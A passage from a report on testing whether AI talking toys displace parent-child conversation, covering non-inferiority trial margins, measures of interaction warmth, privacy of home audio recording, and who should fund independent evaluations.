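The company may update the bear's software during the six-month trial. If it changes the language model in the third month, the result will be an average of the effects of two products. The simplest solution is for the company to freeze the version that the trial families use, apart from urgent safety fixes. If it can't, researchers should rerun the scripted test after every update to check whether the toy's behavior has changed.

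### Showing that a device is a complement

A small trial will often miss a real loss of conversation, so a company that finds no statistically significant loss in one has little basis for advertising its toy as a complement. If 21 families averaged the same number of conversational turns on a day with the toy and a day without it, the data would still be compatible with a loss of 150 turns a day.

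To support the claim, the company needs a *non-inferiority test*, which checks whether any loss is smaller than a margin the researchers set in advance. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups. If the margin is 35 turns a day (5%) and the interval runs from a loss of 20 to a gain of 30, the toy passes. If it runs from a loss of 60 to a gain of 70, the toy fails, even though the average result is a gain of five.

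No trial can prove that the loss is exactly zero, so the choice of margin matters. If the toy has no effect, a trial with a 10% margin needs as many families as the table gives for detecting a 10% fall. A 5% margin needs four times as many, or about 210 per group with a week of recording before the trial and a week during it. By the earlier calculation, a lasting loss of 71 turns a day at 36 months corresponds to about a quarter of a point on a language test. A company could therefore argue that a 10% margin is harmless. Parents who value conversation for its own sake may prefer 5%, and they should have a say in choosing the margin.

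Carelessness can make it easier for a company to get the result it wants in a non-inferiority trial, whereas in most trials it makes it harder. If half the families leave the bear in a cupboard, the average loss is halved and the toy is more likely to pass. Mistakenly counting the toy's voice as conversational turns also makes a pass more likely. The researchers should therefore set a minimum amount of use in advance and report the displacement rate as well as the daily difference. They should also check whether the result holds among families who used the toy a lot, although those families may differ in other ways.

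The trial also needs a second measure, of the quality of interaction, with its own margin.

### Measuring more than turns

Turn counts leave out tone and warmth. Pernaudet and colleagues tried to capture some of this by analysing the sound of parents' speech. Their software extracted many acoustic features and weighted each by how well it predicted children's skills among families who received no visits. This produced two scores for a parent's voice, one linked to language and one to social and emotional skills.

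The home visits raised the second score by 0.11 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.15 in the other. Both increases were statistically significant but much smaller than the increase in turns. The visitors had set families goals for the number of turns, so the measure parents were trying to raise went up most. The same could happen with a toy whose designers aim for a high turn count.

Nobody has to listen to the recordings, which makes this method cheap to use in a large trial. However, the scores don't correspond to any recognisable way of speaking. If a parent's score fell after the family bought a talking bear, nobody could tell her how her speech had changed. The researchers developed the scores with low-income families in the Chicago area, so another team would have to check that they work elsewhere.

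Trained listeners can judge warmth more directly. Without knowing which families have the toy, they could rate short clips for whether the parent notices what the child wants and responds to it. Twenty clips from each family, drawn at random from the whole day, would reveal more than a single play session with everyone on their best behaviour.

To test for cases like the girl who tells her bear about her friend, researchers could, with the parents' consent, note each time a child tells the toy that she is sad or scared, then find out whether a parent had heard about it by the next day. Families without the toy could keep a diary of the upsets their child told them about. If parents with the toy hear about far fewer, the toy may be taking their place when the child most needs them, even if the total number of conversational turns hasn't changed. This is the most intrusive of the tests, because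 researchers would be collecting what children confide.

### Privacy

A recorder that runs for 16 hours captures arguments, phone calls and visitors who never agreed to take part. Newer versions of LENA's software require researchers to upload the audio to servers in the United States. According to *From data to discovery*, European data protection law makes this difficult, and some research proposals have failed on legal rather than ethical grounds. Software that analyses the audio on a computer in the researchers' country, or in the family's home, would avoid the transfer.

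For most of these tests, researchers need only the counts and a few clips, so they could delete the rest of the audio within days. Parents should be able to pause the recorder and erase any part of the day before anyone listens. Researchers also need to decide what they will do if they hear a child being hurt, and should explain this to parents before recording starts.

Toy companies already hold some of this information. Murray and colleagues report that Curio, which makes the toy Grok, keeps transcripts for 90 days, while Miko's privacy policy allows it to keep biometric data for up to three years. The researchers were also able to start talking to Kumma without giving parental consent. A company shouldn't use a displacement study as a reason to collect more data than it already does. It could give the evaluators the times when the toy spoke and its software version, and receive only the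 results in return.

### Who should pay for the tests and run them

Testing costs rise steeply from one method to the next. Starting a LENA project with two recorders can cost up to $20,000 for six months. A trial with two groups of 120 families, each recorded for six days, needs 1,440 days of audio. If each recorder is used five days a week, that takes about 12 recorders for six months, or up to $120,000 if the price rises in proportion. Paying staff to visit families and listen to clips would add to the cost. A large toy company could afford such a trial, but it might be too expensive for a small one.

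Companies should probably pay for most of the testing, since they profit from the product and make the claims about it. But they shouldn't choose the evaluator, set the margin or decide whether to publish. Companies could pay into a common fund that an independent body uses to commission university teams. The teams would register the main outcome and the margin before recruiting families.

Existing evaluators show how hard it is to separate funding from evaluation. PIRG relies on donors, which keeps it independent of the companies but probably rules out large trials. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from philanthropy and industry, including companies whose products it rates. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the institute has full control over its findings and doesn't let companies approve them. Its questions include whether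 a children's product clearly defines a role for adults and whether it supports human connection. Those are the right questions, but its researchers answer them by testing the product and don't measure what happens in families.

Scripted tests are cheap enough to require of every product that converses with young children, and a company could publish its log measures once an outsider had checked them. A trial makes most sense for products that sell in large numbers or that companies advertise as bringing families together. A company that can't afford a trial can still sell a talking toy where the law allows it, as long as it doesn't claim that the toy gives children more time with their parents.
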